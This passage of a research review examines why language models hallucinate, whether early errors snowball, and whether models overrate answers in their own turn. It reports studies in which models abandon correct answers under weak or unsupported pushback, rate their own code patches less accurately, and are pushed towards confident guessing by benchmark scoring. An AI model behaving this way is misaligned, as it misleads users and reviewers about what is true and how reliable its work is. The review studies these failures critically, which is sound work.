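But differences between topics could produce the same runs. Suppose a model gets 55% of the facts right on half of the topics and 20% on the other half, and that no answer affects any other. Three errors in a row then suggest that the topic is a hard one. By Bayes' rule, accuracy would be 46% after one correct answer and 54% after four in a row, and 33% after one error and 25% after three in a row. All four numbers are within 3 points of the observed ones, so the runs are no evidence that one error causes the next.

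*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether early errors cause later ones. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 183 people, and the researchers then made the first sentence false and had the model continue from there. For example, they changed "Harrison Ford is an American actor, born on July 13, 1942" to "born on July 14, 1943". The table shows the percentage of factual claims that an automatic check against Wikipedia and Google supported.

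| First sentence | First sentence itself | Second sentence | Everything after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| As GPT-4o wrote it | 97.08 | 92.01 | 90.79 |
| Made false | 82.95 | 91.50 | 91.17 |

The planted error had almost no effect on the second sentence and none on the biography as a whole. In the unaltered biographies, an error was slightly more likely to be followed by another in the next claim, with a correlation of about 0.1, but had no measurable relation to errors in later claims.

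Longer biographies were still less accurate, with precision falling from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to facts exhaustion: the model uses its most reliable knowledge first, then has to add details it is less sure of. As evidence, they found that 400 words split between two parts of a person's life were 2.25 to 2.86 points more accurate than 400 words on one part. Changing the length of the text before a given section made no difference to that section's accuracy. Facts exhaustion may not explain the errors in every kind of long text. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025), as cited by Obaid ul Islam and colleagues, found that hallucinations are also more common towards the end of long summaries, where the source document supplies the facts.

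The apparent conflict between this result and the snowballing study may come from the kind of error involved. A wrong birth date hardly constrains the rest of a biography, which can still list the right films. But if a model says 9677 is not prime, any factor it gives to justify the claim will be false. Planting a false statement that needs support, such as that an actor won an award for a certain film, might have more effect than planting a wrong date. Zhao and colleagues also tested only one model, and its own errors may affect it differently from planted ones.

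### Whether larger models snowball faster

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that snowballing occurs in long answers and gets worse as models grow. The July 2026 study covers 11 open models from three families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. A version of Claude with web search split their answers into single claims and looked for evidence on each. The study counts a claim as false if Claude found no support for it.

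The next table gives the results for Qwen3 models on LongFact++, a set of open-ended factual prompts. The last two columns are calculated from the two before them.

| Parameters | False at the start | Relative rise by the end | False at the end | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 71.8% | 8.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 56.9% | 18.6 |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49.4% | 22.9 |
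| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 41.7% | 20.5 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34.1% | 15.4 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28.1% | 17.0 |

Chakrabarti emphasizes the relative rise, which grows up to 39-fold with model size on one of the three benchmarks. But larger models make fewer false claims both at the start and at the end of an answer, and their relative rise is large mainly because it starts from a small number. In percentage points, the rise is greatest for the model with 4 billion parameters. The 39-fold figure also compares the largest model with one whose error rate started at about 90%, and so could rise by at most about 11% in relative terms.

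Chakrabarti next measured how often a false claim followed another false claim and how often one followed a supported claim. The relative risk is the first rate divided by the second. These figures include only answers with both kinds of claim, to reduce the influence of topics about which a model knows everything or nothing.

| Parameters | False after a supported claim | False after a false claim | Relative risk |
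|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

Larger models again do better in both columns. At 1.7 billion parameters and above, the gap between the columns stays at 20 or 21 points, and the ratio grows because the values in the first column fall.

Topic difficulty remains a serious rival explanation. Restricting the analysis to mixed answers controls for it only crudely, but still removed much of the effect, since the relative risk for the largest of these models was 2.85 without the restriction. Difficulty also varies within an answer, because a model may know an actor's films but not the actor's childhood, and neighbouring claims tend to be about the same subject. Suppose 15% of claims are false in one half of an answer and 60% in the other, and no claim influences the next. Then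 29% of the claims that follow a supported claim would be false, compared with 51% of those that follow a false one. The relative risk would be 1.73, almost exactly the figure in the bottom row of the table.

#### Comparing a model with a stronger one

Chakrabarti's own explanation is that a model makes a random choice among candidate tokens, commits to it, and keeps building on it after its uncertainty has passed. The study measures this by comparing each model with a larger one, usually from the same family, which it calls the oracle. For a possible next token x, the disagreement between the two is

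d(x) = log p_model(x) − log p_oracle(x)

It is positive if the model gives the token more probability than the oracle does. Averaged over the tokens that the model might write, the squared disagreement splits into two parts:

mean of d² = (mean of d)² + variance of d

The mean of d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Chakrabarti calls the bias. The variance of d, which Chakrabarti calls the risk, measures how much the disagreement depends on which token the model draws.

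For example, suppose the model gives the years 1942 and 1943 a probability of 0.5 each, while the oracle gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The disagreement is −0.59 for 1942 and 1.61 for 1943. Its mean, the bias, is 0.51, or 0.26 when squared, and its variance is 1.21. Most of the total of 1.47 is risk, because the model is as likely to draw 1943, which has a low probability under the oracle, as 1942, which has a high one.

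At the first false claim in an answer, the model's own uncertainty about the next token rises sharply, as do both kinds of disagreement. The uncertainty falls halfway back to normal within one token, while the spread of the disagreement takes 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to do the same. For a few tokens, then, the model writes confidently while the oracle still disagrees about the continuation.

Chakrabarti concludes that this risk is invisible to the model. That follows from the definition, because the variance depends on another model's probabilities, but the model may still be able to notice its mistakes. GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims when Zhang and colleagues asked about them separately. The emphasis on random draws is also questionable, because the relative risk was still between 1.43 and 2.14 on a smaller set of prompts with greedy decoding, which involves no random draws.

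#### The intervention

To test whether the risk causes later errors, Chakrabarti let the oracle read along as the model wrote. Whenever the oracle strongly favoured a token that the model underrated, the procedure changed the model's probabilities to

q(x) ∝ p_model(x) × exp(−λ(d(x) − μ)² + ν d(x))

where μ is the mean disagreement. The squared term makes tokens less likely the further their disagreement lies from that mean. The number λ sets the strength, and ν keeps the mean where it was. The intervention therefore reduces the variance while leaving the average disagreement unchanged.

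The share of false claims in the rest of the answer fell by between 35% and 74% in six models. In Qwen3-14B it fell from 21.9% to 8.8%, and in OLMo-3-7B from 60.6% to 39.4%. The answers were about as long as before and contained nearly as many claims, so the models did not improve simply by saying less.

This shows that a stronger model can steer a weaker one away from false claims, but it is much weaker evidence that the early false claims caused the later ones. The procedure intervened about 16 to 48 times in answers of roughly 256 tokens, so it could prevent later errors directly, not only by preventing earlier ones. It also used the oracle's probability for every candidate token. Keeping the average disagreement fixed doesn't remove that information, because the formula can still suppress a particular false name to which the oracle assigns a low probability. Repeating the intervention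 with an oracle that has no more knowledge than the model would help show whether the lower variance or the oracle's knowledge reduces the errors.

The reductions are also best cases, because Chakrabarti chose the best of 12 settings for each model after seeing the results. He describes them as an upper limit that a practical method could not be expected to reach. For four of the six models, the test also used only 17 to 23 original answers per model.

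A second version tests the causal question more directly. It changed probabilities only between one false claim and the next, and it prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. But Chakrabarti selected pairs in which the second claim was false, so the error rate in the comparison group was 100%. Almost any change that led the model to write something else would have lowered it. In Qwen3-8B, 61% to 67% of the second claims were still false after the intervention, whereas only 50% of the claims that follow a false one in that model's mixed answers are false. The intervention therefore did no better in Qwen3-8B than a fresh attempt might have.

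### Where the first false claim comes from

Snowballing requires a first error. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain such errors without assuming that a model commits to what it has already said. For example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's date of birth and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. Each reply was a few characters long, so it had no earlier falsehood to build on.

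Their argument compares writing true statements with recognizing them. Take a collection of plausible statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random false ones, and try to sort them. A language model can serve as the sorter if one accepts every statement whose probability is above a certain threshold. A model that rarely writes falsehoods must give them little probability, so it would sort well. It follows that if nothing in the training data allows good sorting, the model must write falsehoods. In the simplest case, Kalai and colleagues prove that

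error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error) − |V| / |E| − c

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements and c measures miscalibration at the threshold. For the birthday of a person who never appears in the training data, sorting is no better than a coin toss, with an error of about one half. There are 364 wrong dates against one right date and "I don't know", so the second term is tiny. If c is also small, the model will nearly always be wrong.

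Pretraining tends to make c small, because the model could otherwise lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors but has a large c. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, the lower bound on the error rate is roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

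The proof does not depend on the model writing one token at a time. Kalai and colleagues remark that, statistically, this matters no more than people speaking one word at a time. The same bound would apply to a model that produced whole paragraphs at once, if it fitted its training text equally well. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, names next-word pretraining as a source of pressure towards hallucination. This is compatible with the proof, because predicting the next word is one way of fitting the distribution of text.

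Post-training could teach models to admit ignorance, but the benchmarks that developers try to do well on discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 30% sure of an answer, guessing has an expected score of 0.3 and abstaining scores 0. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the same guess has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, stresses that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

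The bound counts an answer as wrong whether it contains one falsehood or ten, so it does not cover how one falsehood leads to another. GPT-4's answer about 9677 contains a first error and a later one. The first is the word "No", which this theory would attribute to the model being poor at the task. The later error is the factorization 13 × 745, which the theory does not address. GPT-4 could reject that factorization when asked about it separately, and snowballing explains the error well.

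In long biographies, most later errors seem to have the same cause as first errors. The model lacks the fact it needs, and would probably have made the mistake even if all the earlier text had been correct. In repetitive tasks, by contrast, earlier mistakes lower accuracy on steps that the model can otherwise do almost perfectly.

These differences affect which remedies should work. Training a model to take back a wrong "No" would prevent the invented factors but not the wrong first word. Training it to say that it has not yet worked out whether 9677 is prime would prevent both, since there would be no answer to justify. Neither would supply the facts a model lacks when it writes a biography, though a model that abstains could leave out the details it doesn't know.

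## Whether models are overconfident because an answer is their own

A model that is confident in an answer has little reason to look for a mistake in it. It may be overconfident just because the answer is its own. Researchers call this ownership bias, choice-supportive bias or self-attribution bias. High confidence alone does not prove this bias, because a model may overrate every answer it reads. A good test keeps the answer the same and changes only whether the model can see it, or who appears to have written it.

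### Showing a model its first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, questions about the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. The model got about 76% of the questions right.

In a second message, the researchers told Gemma about another language model, the adviser, and gave its accuracy as a figure between 50% and 100%. The adviser agreed with Gemma's answer, disagreed with it, or gave no visible answer. The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could choose its answers and accuracy. Gemma then gave a final answer.

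In half of the runs, Gemma's first answer stayed in the conversation. In the other half, the researchers replaced it with "xx" and told the model so. This let them record the model's confidence in its first answer and then hide the answer from it, which is impossible with people. They measured confidence from the probabilities of the two options, rescaled to match the model's accuracy on other questions.

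The table shows how often Gemma changed its mind. The figure of about 12% follows from the other hidden-answer figures.

| Adviser | First answer shown | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 0% | Near 0% |
| Gives no visible answer | 0% | About 12% |
| Disagrees | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Average | 13.1% | 32.5% |

Part of the difference may be due to chance rather than bias. Gemma drew its answers at random from its probabilities, so when it could not see its first answer, its second sometimes differed. Confidence is better evidence of bias because it comes from the probabilities, not from a single draw. Seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by 0.21, although this gave it no new information. When it saw neither its own answer nor the adviser's, its confidence barely changed.

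Self-delusion predicts this, since the model seems to treat its own sampled answer as evidence about the city. Kumaran and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that a model uses a choice it can see in place of the evidence behind that choice. Three other models also changed their minds less often when they could see their first answer, by 16.7 percentage points in Gemma 3 27B, 15.3 in GPT-4o and 24.5 in o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

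### Copying, context and another model's answer

Gemma might copy any answer it sees. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers is even, a task it can do perfectly, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these wrong answers but only 8.8% of its own. It therefore reconsiders the question. However, this question is too easy to make Gemma unsure, so the result does not rule out that it relies on a visible answer when it is unsure.

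Another possibility is that text in the context outweighs knowledge the model recalls from training. To test this, the researchers invented cities with four-letter names and listed 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt. Even with everything it needed in the context, the model changed its answer in only 17.2% of cases when it was shown its earlier answer, compared with 33.2% when it was not. Most of the effect remained, with a gap of 16.0 points instead of 19.4, and the paper is inconsistent about whether that reduction is statistically significant.

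The effect disappeared when the researchers said that the first answer came from another language model. Gemma then chose a different answer in 33.2% of cases when the first answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. If seeing any answer were enough to pull the model towards it, Gemma should have chosen a different answer less often when the first one was visible. The wrong drafts in *Contextual Drag* did mislead a model that had not written them, but those were worked solutions, whereas Gemma saw only a letter.

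Besides changing the author, the new message said that the other model was similar in size to Gemma and that its accuracy was unknown. The original message had no such remark about Gemma's accuracy. Gemma may have ignored the answer because of this warning. Crediting the answer to another model with a stated accuracy of 76%, the same as Gemma's, would show whether authorship matters by itself.

### Too much weight on opposing advice

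The same experiment shows why a model can be overconfident and still give way easily. Suppose a model has confidence p in its answer, and an adviser with accuracy r picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should become

p′ = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r)

With p = 0.8 and r = 0.7, the new confidence is 0.63, so the model should keep its answer. When Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice changed its confidence by an average of 2.58 times the Bayesian amount. In this example, that would lower its confidence to 0.37 and make it switch. Agreeing advice changed its confidence by 1.095 times the Bayesian amount, which is nearly right.

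The formula also implies that a model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma switched much sooner:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch below a confidence of | Switched more often than not below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

With two options, an adviser who is right 50% of the time is no better than a coin toss, so their advice should not change anyone's mind. Gemma still usually followed such an adviser unless its own confidence was at least 0.77.

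The two biases work against each other. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was on average 0.30 too low when the answer was hidden, but 0.09 too high when it was visible. In GPT-4o, the advice had the stronger effect. Without advice, GPT-4o changed its answer in 0.7% of cases when it could see its first answer and 35.2% when it could not. When the adviser disagreed, the figures were 83.8% and 87.9%, so seeing its first answer made little difference.

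Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may teach models to defer to others. But if the models were simply deferring, they should also have given too much weight to advice that agreed with them, and they hardly did. A second bias, giving too much weight to advice that contradicts them, would help explain Kim and Khashabi's finding that users could change models' answers with a short, unsupported reply.

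### Calibration before and after post-training

Ownership bias is only one possible cause of overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They tested the tuned versions with both plain-text and chat-format prompts. The table shows the average calibration error for each of their four confidence measures.

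| Version | Option probabilities | P(True) | Percentage | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 0.062 | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Tuned model, plain text | 0.193 | 0.272 | 0.548 | 0.453 |
| Tuned model, answer in the assistant's turn | 0.220 | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Tuned model, answer in the user's message | – | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

In the first column, the model computes a probability for each option before it has given any answer. Post-training tripled the calibration error there, from 0.062 to 0.193, and the chat format added only another 0.027. Accuracy rose from 68.1% to 71.8% with post-training, and then to 72.9% with the chat format. Since the model had not yet answered, this loss of calibration cannot be explained by the model favoring an answer because it is its own.

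The first column also doesn't show that the tuned models are too confident on average. If the probabilities of the four options add up to 1, they average 25%, which is also the share of options that are right. The error must then come from probabilities that are too extreme: too high for the favourite and too low for the others.

To test whether ownership affects confidence, the researchers placed each of the four options in turn in the assistant's message or the user's, and asked the tuned model how likely the option was to be right. Average confidence was higher when the option was in the assistant's message, by 0.158 with P(True), 0.181 with percentages and 0.268 with phrases. The gap varied widely between models. With percentages, it was 0.015 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.354 for Qwen3 30B. GPT-5.2, a closed model, showed gaps of 0.076, 0.112 and 0.222 on the same three measures.

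The label therefore affects confidence, but in this test the model's "own answer" means any answer the researchers put in its turn. At least three of the four options on each question were not the model's choice. The experiment cannot show whether post-training created the gap, because the base models have no chat roles.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues see the result as evidence against sycophancy, because a model that deferred to users should trust a user's answer more. But in their prompt, the user presents the answer as part of a test question and never claims to believe it, so the model has little to defer to.

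### Whether the lower confidence is more informative

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving a model's answer into a user's message before asking how confident the model is in it. In their main experiment, this lowered the average calibration error on all three measures in which the model is asked about a given answer. However, three of the four options were wrong, and the models were far too confident overall, so anything that lowered their confidence would have reduced the error. A model that gives every option 79% is no better at telling right options from wrong ones than a model that gives every option 61%, but its calibration error is 0.54 instead of 0.36.

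The Brier score makes it possible to estimate how much of the improvement such a general drop could explain. It has two parts:

Brier score = (mean confidence − share right)² + variance of (confidence − outcome)

Subtracting the same amount from every rating changes only the first term. The models' ratings of the four options averaged 79% under the assistant's label and 61% under the user's (totals of about 315% and 243%). Lowering every rating by that 18-point difference would have reduced the Brier score by 0.161, and the actual reduction was 0.195. With P(True), the same calculation gives a reduction of 0.052, and the actual reduction was 0.088.

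A uniform drop in confidence could therefore account for about 80% of the improvement with percentages and 60% with P(True). The rest might come from the models distinguishing right from wrong options better, or from larger drops in the most overconfident models.

A model that gave every option 25%, whether right or wrong, would have a Brier score of 0.1875. When the answers were labeled as the user's, the tested models averaged 0.208 with P(True), 0.352 with percentages and 0.181 with phrases, so only phrases beat that baseline, and only slightly. The two Qwen3 models did much better with phrases, scoring about 0.06. A uniform drop in ratings could not produce a score this low without a real difference between the ratings of right and wrong options.

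A direct test would use the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guesses and 1 for perfect separation, and lowering every rating by the same amount doesn't change it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues instead plotted confidence for right and wrong options and found no clear distinction overall. One group of wrong options suggests better separation under the user's label, since models rated them close to 0 under that label but as high as 60% under the assistant's.

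The gap also appeared outside multiple-choice questions. It averaged between 0.075 and 0.196 on versions of the MMLU questions without listed options, and between 0.101 and 0.195 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. But on GSM8K, Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B showed almost no gap on two of the three measures.

### Models rating their own code

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models could tell good answers from bad ones. Models wrote patches, small changes to a program's code, for problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software projects. The benchmark's tests showed whether each patch worked, and a model rated, on a ten-point scale, how likely the patch was to be correct.

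The researchers compared three arrangements. In the baseline, the patch appeared in a user's message in a new context. In the second, it was in an earlier assistant message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model wrote the patch and rated it in the same reply.

For a model's own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier assistant message, and 0.89 when the model rated the patch in the same reply. Given a random working patch and a random failing one, the model would therefore rank them wrongly about once in 100 times in the baseline, and about 8 and 11 times in 100 in the other two arrangements. For another model's patches, the AUROC was 0.99 even in those two arrangements.

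The paper is inconsistent about which model these figures describe. The text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the rater throughout, but according to the plot's caption, GPT-5 rated its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 also rated them. The caption is more likely to be right, because all the plotted ratings are of GPT-5's code.

In that case, the drop from 0.99 to between 0.89 and 0.92 is good evidence that the arrangement matters, because GPT-5 was the rater throughout. The comparison with the other model's patches is weaker evidence, because the rater changed along with the authorship, and Claude Sonnet 4 may be less affected by where a patch appears.

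A uniform rise in confidence cannot explain the lower AUROC. When patches appeared in the model's own turn, its ratings of failing patches rose clearly, while its ratings of working patches rose less. For these patches, then, a fresh context both lowered the model's ratings and helped it tell which patches were wrong. Either the new label or the missing history could have helped.

Khullar and colleagues also had models rate one another's patches for correctness. Putting a patch in the rater's own turn generally raised the patch's rating most when the rater had written it. This differs from the multiple-choice results, where models trusted options that the experimenters had put in their turn. A model may recognize its own text in some way, as G. and Lindsey's results also suggest.

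The role label had no consistent effect on how models judged text they had not written. When ten models rated how harmful essays were, three became more lenient if an essay appeared to be their own and seven became stricter. In the study's security tests, models often underestimated the risk of their own actions.

### Accepting a correction

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found no sign that models resist corrections to their own work, as overconfidence might lead them to do. They used instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. When a model's draft broke an instruction, they looked for a small edit that fixed the problem without breaking another instruction, and confirmed it with the program.

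The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in its original conversation. A different model judged the same draft and edit in a new conversation. Neither model was told that a program had checked the edit. Each made the decision three times, and the table shows how often they rejected the correct fix.

| Author of the draft | Drafts | Author rejected | Other model rejected |
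|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% |
| All | 85 | 15.3% | 20.4% |

Models rejected fixes to their own answers 5.1 percentage points less often than other models did (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7). Taken at face value, this makes it unlikely that models are strongly biased against correcting their own answers. But models all rejected fixes to their own answers at similar rates, while the other models' rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%. Much of the difference therefore seems to depend on how often the other model rejected fixes. If it rejected many, it could hide a model's reluctance to correct its own answer, and the confidence interval does not account for that. Guey and Bougault say they cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 points.

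A fresh copy of the same model would have been a better comparison, because it would have the same standards as the author. In a smaller pilot with two models, authors and the other model each accepted 84.0% of the fixes. But that pilot also compared different models.

When authors rejected a fix, 38 of their 39 stated reasons pointed to a flaw in the fix, such as an added name that spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme. The other was a plain preference for the original. This is weak evidence against ownership bias, since a model that favours its own draft could also justify its choice by finding fault with the fix.

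In this task, unlike the other experiments, someone has already proposed a specific improvement, so the model does not have to find the error or say how confident it is. Kumaran and colleagues found that models give opposing advice too much weight, so a proposed edit might overcome any extra confidence the model has in its draft. A model that is bad at finding its own mistakes could still accept a correction readily.

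### Arguments credited to the model itself

Most of these experiments test whether a model favours the answer it has already given. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) instead attributed the argument against that answer to the model. They first told a model to write one to ten sentences arguing for a wrong option on an MMLU question. In a new session, the model answered the question without seeing the argument. If it was right, they showed it the argument and asked again.

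In one condition, the prompt presented the argument without naming a source. In the other, it added that the model had produced the argument in an earlier session when asked the same question. Across seven models, the share of right answers abandoned rose from 48.7% in the first condition to 55.7% in the second, or by 7.1 points before rounding.

The increase ranged from 0.5 points in Llama-3.1-8B to 18.7 points in Qwen3.5-4B. Llama-3.1-8B had little room for an increase, since it abandoned 97.3% of its right answers even without the added sentence. Room for an increase doesn't fully explain the range, however, because GPT-5.1 and Gemma-4-26B abandoned right answers at almost the same rate, about 23%, when the argument had no named source, yet the added sentence raised the rate by 7.0 points in GPT-5.1 and only 0.9 in Gemma.

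This result is evidence against ownership bias if the term means that a model sticks to its first answer. But the result fits if the term means that a model trusts whatever it takes to be its own. The model then chooses between its earlier answer and the argument credited to it, which comes with several sentences of reasoning.

The added sentence also gives the model a reason to doubt its current answer. A person who learned that they had once argued for a different answer to the same question should become less sure of their current one. Here the information was misleading, because the model had argued for the wrong option only on instruction. The study did not include a control that credited the argument to another named model, so it can't show whether the model gives more weight to its own arguments or to any argument with a named source.

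Whether the model had actually written the argument made less difference. Nikeghbal and colleagues also showed models ten-sentence arguments that other models had written, again without naming a source. On average, models abandoned 48.6% of their correct answers after reading these and 50.2% after reading their own arguments. Some models were more easily misled by their own arguments and others by those of other models.

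### When saying who wrote something matters

What a model was told about who wrote an answer had a large effect in some of these experiments and almost none in others, as the next table shows. Guey and Bougault's result comes from an early pilot with 11 drafts, in which they told the same model either that a draft was its own or that it was another model's.

| Study | What the researchers said | What the statement described | Effect |
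|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Another model gave this answer | A visible letter | The tendency to keep a visible answer disappeared |
| Khullar and colleagues | You wrote this, another model did, or nothing | A code patch in a user's message | Average ratings usually differed by less than half a point out of ten |
| Guey and Bougault | You wrote this, or another model did | A draft with proposed fixes | The model accepted 44.3% of fixes to its "own" draft and 43.5% to the other's |
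| Nikeghbal and colleagues | You produced this earlier | An argument against the model's answer | Models abandoned 7.1 points more right answers |

One likely reason for the difference is that a patch gives the model more to evaluate than a letter does. The letter "b" contains no reasoning to check, so the model has only its source to help it decide how far to trust it. A patch contains the code itself, which the model can judge without knowing who wrote it. If so, telling a model who wrote an answer should matter most when the model is unsure and has little other information.

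The statements also differ in what they add to the conversation. When Khullar and colleagues told a model that it had written a patch, the patch was still in a user's message, and nothing in the conversation showed the model writing it. The large effects appeared only when the patch was in the model's own turn, where no statement was needed. But in the latitude experiment, the sentence about another model replaced one that called the answer Gemma's original answer, so it removed an existing sign of ownership.

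The other two statements conveyed more than authorship. The one telling Gemma that another model gave the answer included a warning that its accuracy was unknown. The one telling a model that it had once argued for a different option implied that it had changed its mind. Either the warning or the implication could affect a model's confidence even if it had no preference for its own work.

These explanations are conjectures, because the studies also differ in their models, tasks and measures. Still, they show why telling a model that another model wrote a text may not have the same effect as moving the text out of the assistant's turn. A developer who wants a model to judge its own code more strictly cannot assume that falsely naming another author will work. In the code experiment, ratings were better when the patch appeared in a user's message in a new context, whether or not the prompt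 named an author.

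## Whether critiquing another answer works better than self-reflection

To catch mistakes, a developer can ask a model to review its own answer or arrange an external critique, which can involve any of four changes. The developer can move the answer from the assistant's turn to a user's message, run the review in a fresh context, have a different model write or review the answer, or give the reviewer true outside information, such as the result of running a program. The first two changes can only help a model use what it already knows, while the last two can add knowledge it lacks.

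The evidence is strongest for giving the model outside information, fairly good for using a reviewer from a different model family, and mixed for starting a fresh context. Presenting a model's own answer as someone else's helps a lot with planted errors, but it led three small models to correct only 4.3% to 10.8% of the natural errors they had previously failed to correct.

### Reflection without outside information

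In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had four models of the time answer questions, then go through two rounds of reviewing their answers and answering again. The table shows the percentage of right answers at the start and after each round. It covers GSM8K's word problems and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA |
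|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 → 75.1 → 74.7 | 75.8 → 38.1 → 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 → 91.5 → 89.0 | 82.0 → 79.5 → 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 → 88.0 → 90.0 | 84.0 → 81.5 → 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0 → 43.5 → 36.5 | 64.0 → 37.5 → 36.5 |

Every model scored lower at the end than at the start. The small drops for GPT-4 Turbo are uncertain because each test used only 200 questions. When the review request was worded differently, GPT-4 Turbo finished at 91.0% on GSM8K, half a percentage point below its starting score.

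Persistence cannot explain the largest drops in accuracy. GPT-3.5 lost 37.7 percentage points on CommonSenseQA in one round, so it must have abandoned the right answer on at least that share of the questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking a model to review its answer can push it towards another option. Self-reflection can therefore fail because the model can't tell which answers need changing, and so keeps a wrong answer or gives up a right one.

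Some earlier studies had reported large gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Under this rule, the model never revises a right answer, and it can rule out each option it has already tried. Each question has five options, so guessing at random among the untried ones would raise accuracy to 87.9% after two rounds.

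Other gains from self-correction arose because the initial prompt was poor. In a task that requires a text to include certain words, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1 with an earlier study's prompts. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement clearly in the initial prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found the same two problems in other studies. It concluded that no major work had shown successful self-correction on general tasks by prompting alone. According to the survey, the bottleneck was finding the error, since models could usually revise an answer once they had reliable feedback on what was wrong. Self-correction worked when a tool such as a code interpreter supplied the feedback, and after fine-tuning on large sets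 of feedback, often with more than 100,000 examples. It also worked on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, such as the Game of 24.

Later work complicates this account. Tsui's experiments show that a model may fail to correct an error in its own turn even though it can find the same error in a user's message, so the failure depends partly on whose turn the error appears in. Jiang and colleagues found that models sometimes fail to use even clear, accurate feedback.

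### Degeneration of thought and debate

A well-known argument for external critique is that once a model has become confident in an answer, it cannot produce new ideas by reflecting on it, even if the answer is wrong. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) defines this as "degeneration of thought".

In one of their examples, a model had to work out how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The answer is 4, because the trip around the larger circle adds a turn to the three that the ratio of the radii suggests. A model that gave the tempting answer, 3, reviewed its formula, found no error and expressed confidence in its answer. In a debate, a second debater pointed out the extra turn, and a judge accepted 4.

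The debaters and the judge were all language models. The second debater was prompted to disagree with the first, and the judge could end the debate once it identified a correct solution. On 200 such trick questions, GPT-3.5 alone got 26.0% right. Self-reflection raised this to 27.5%, self-consistency (taking the majority answer from several separate attempts) to 29.5%, and debate to 37.0%.

These questions favor a debater told to disagree, because GPT-3.5's unaided answers were wrong 74% of the time. On questions that a model mostly gets right, the same instruction would usually make the second debater argue against a correct answer.

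Liang and colleagues also measured how often the position changed between rounds, and found much less disagreement in self-reflection than in debate, though the debaters had been told to disagree. The low figure for self-reflection shows that the model stuck to its answers, but not that it did so out of confidence.

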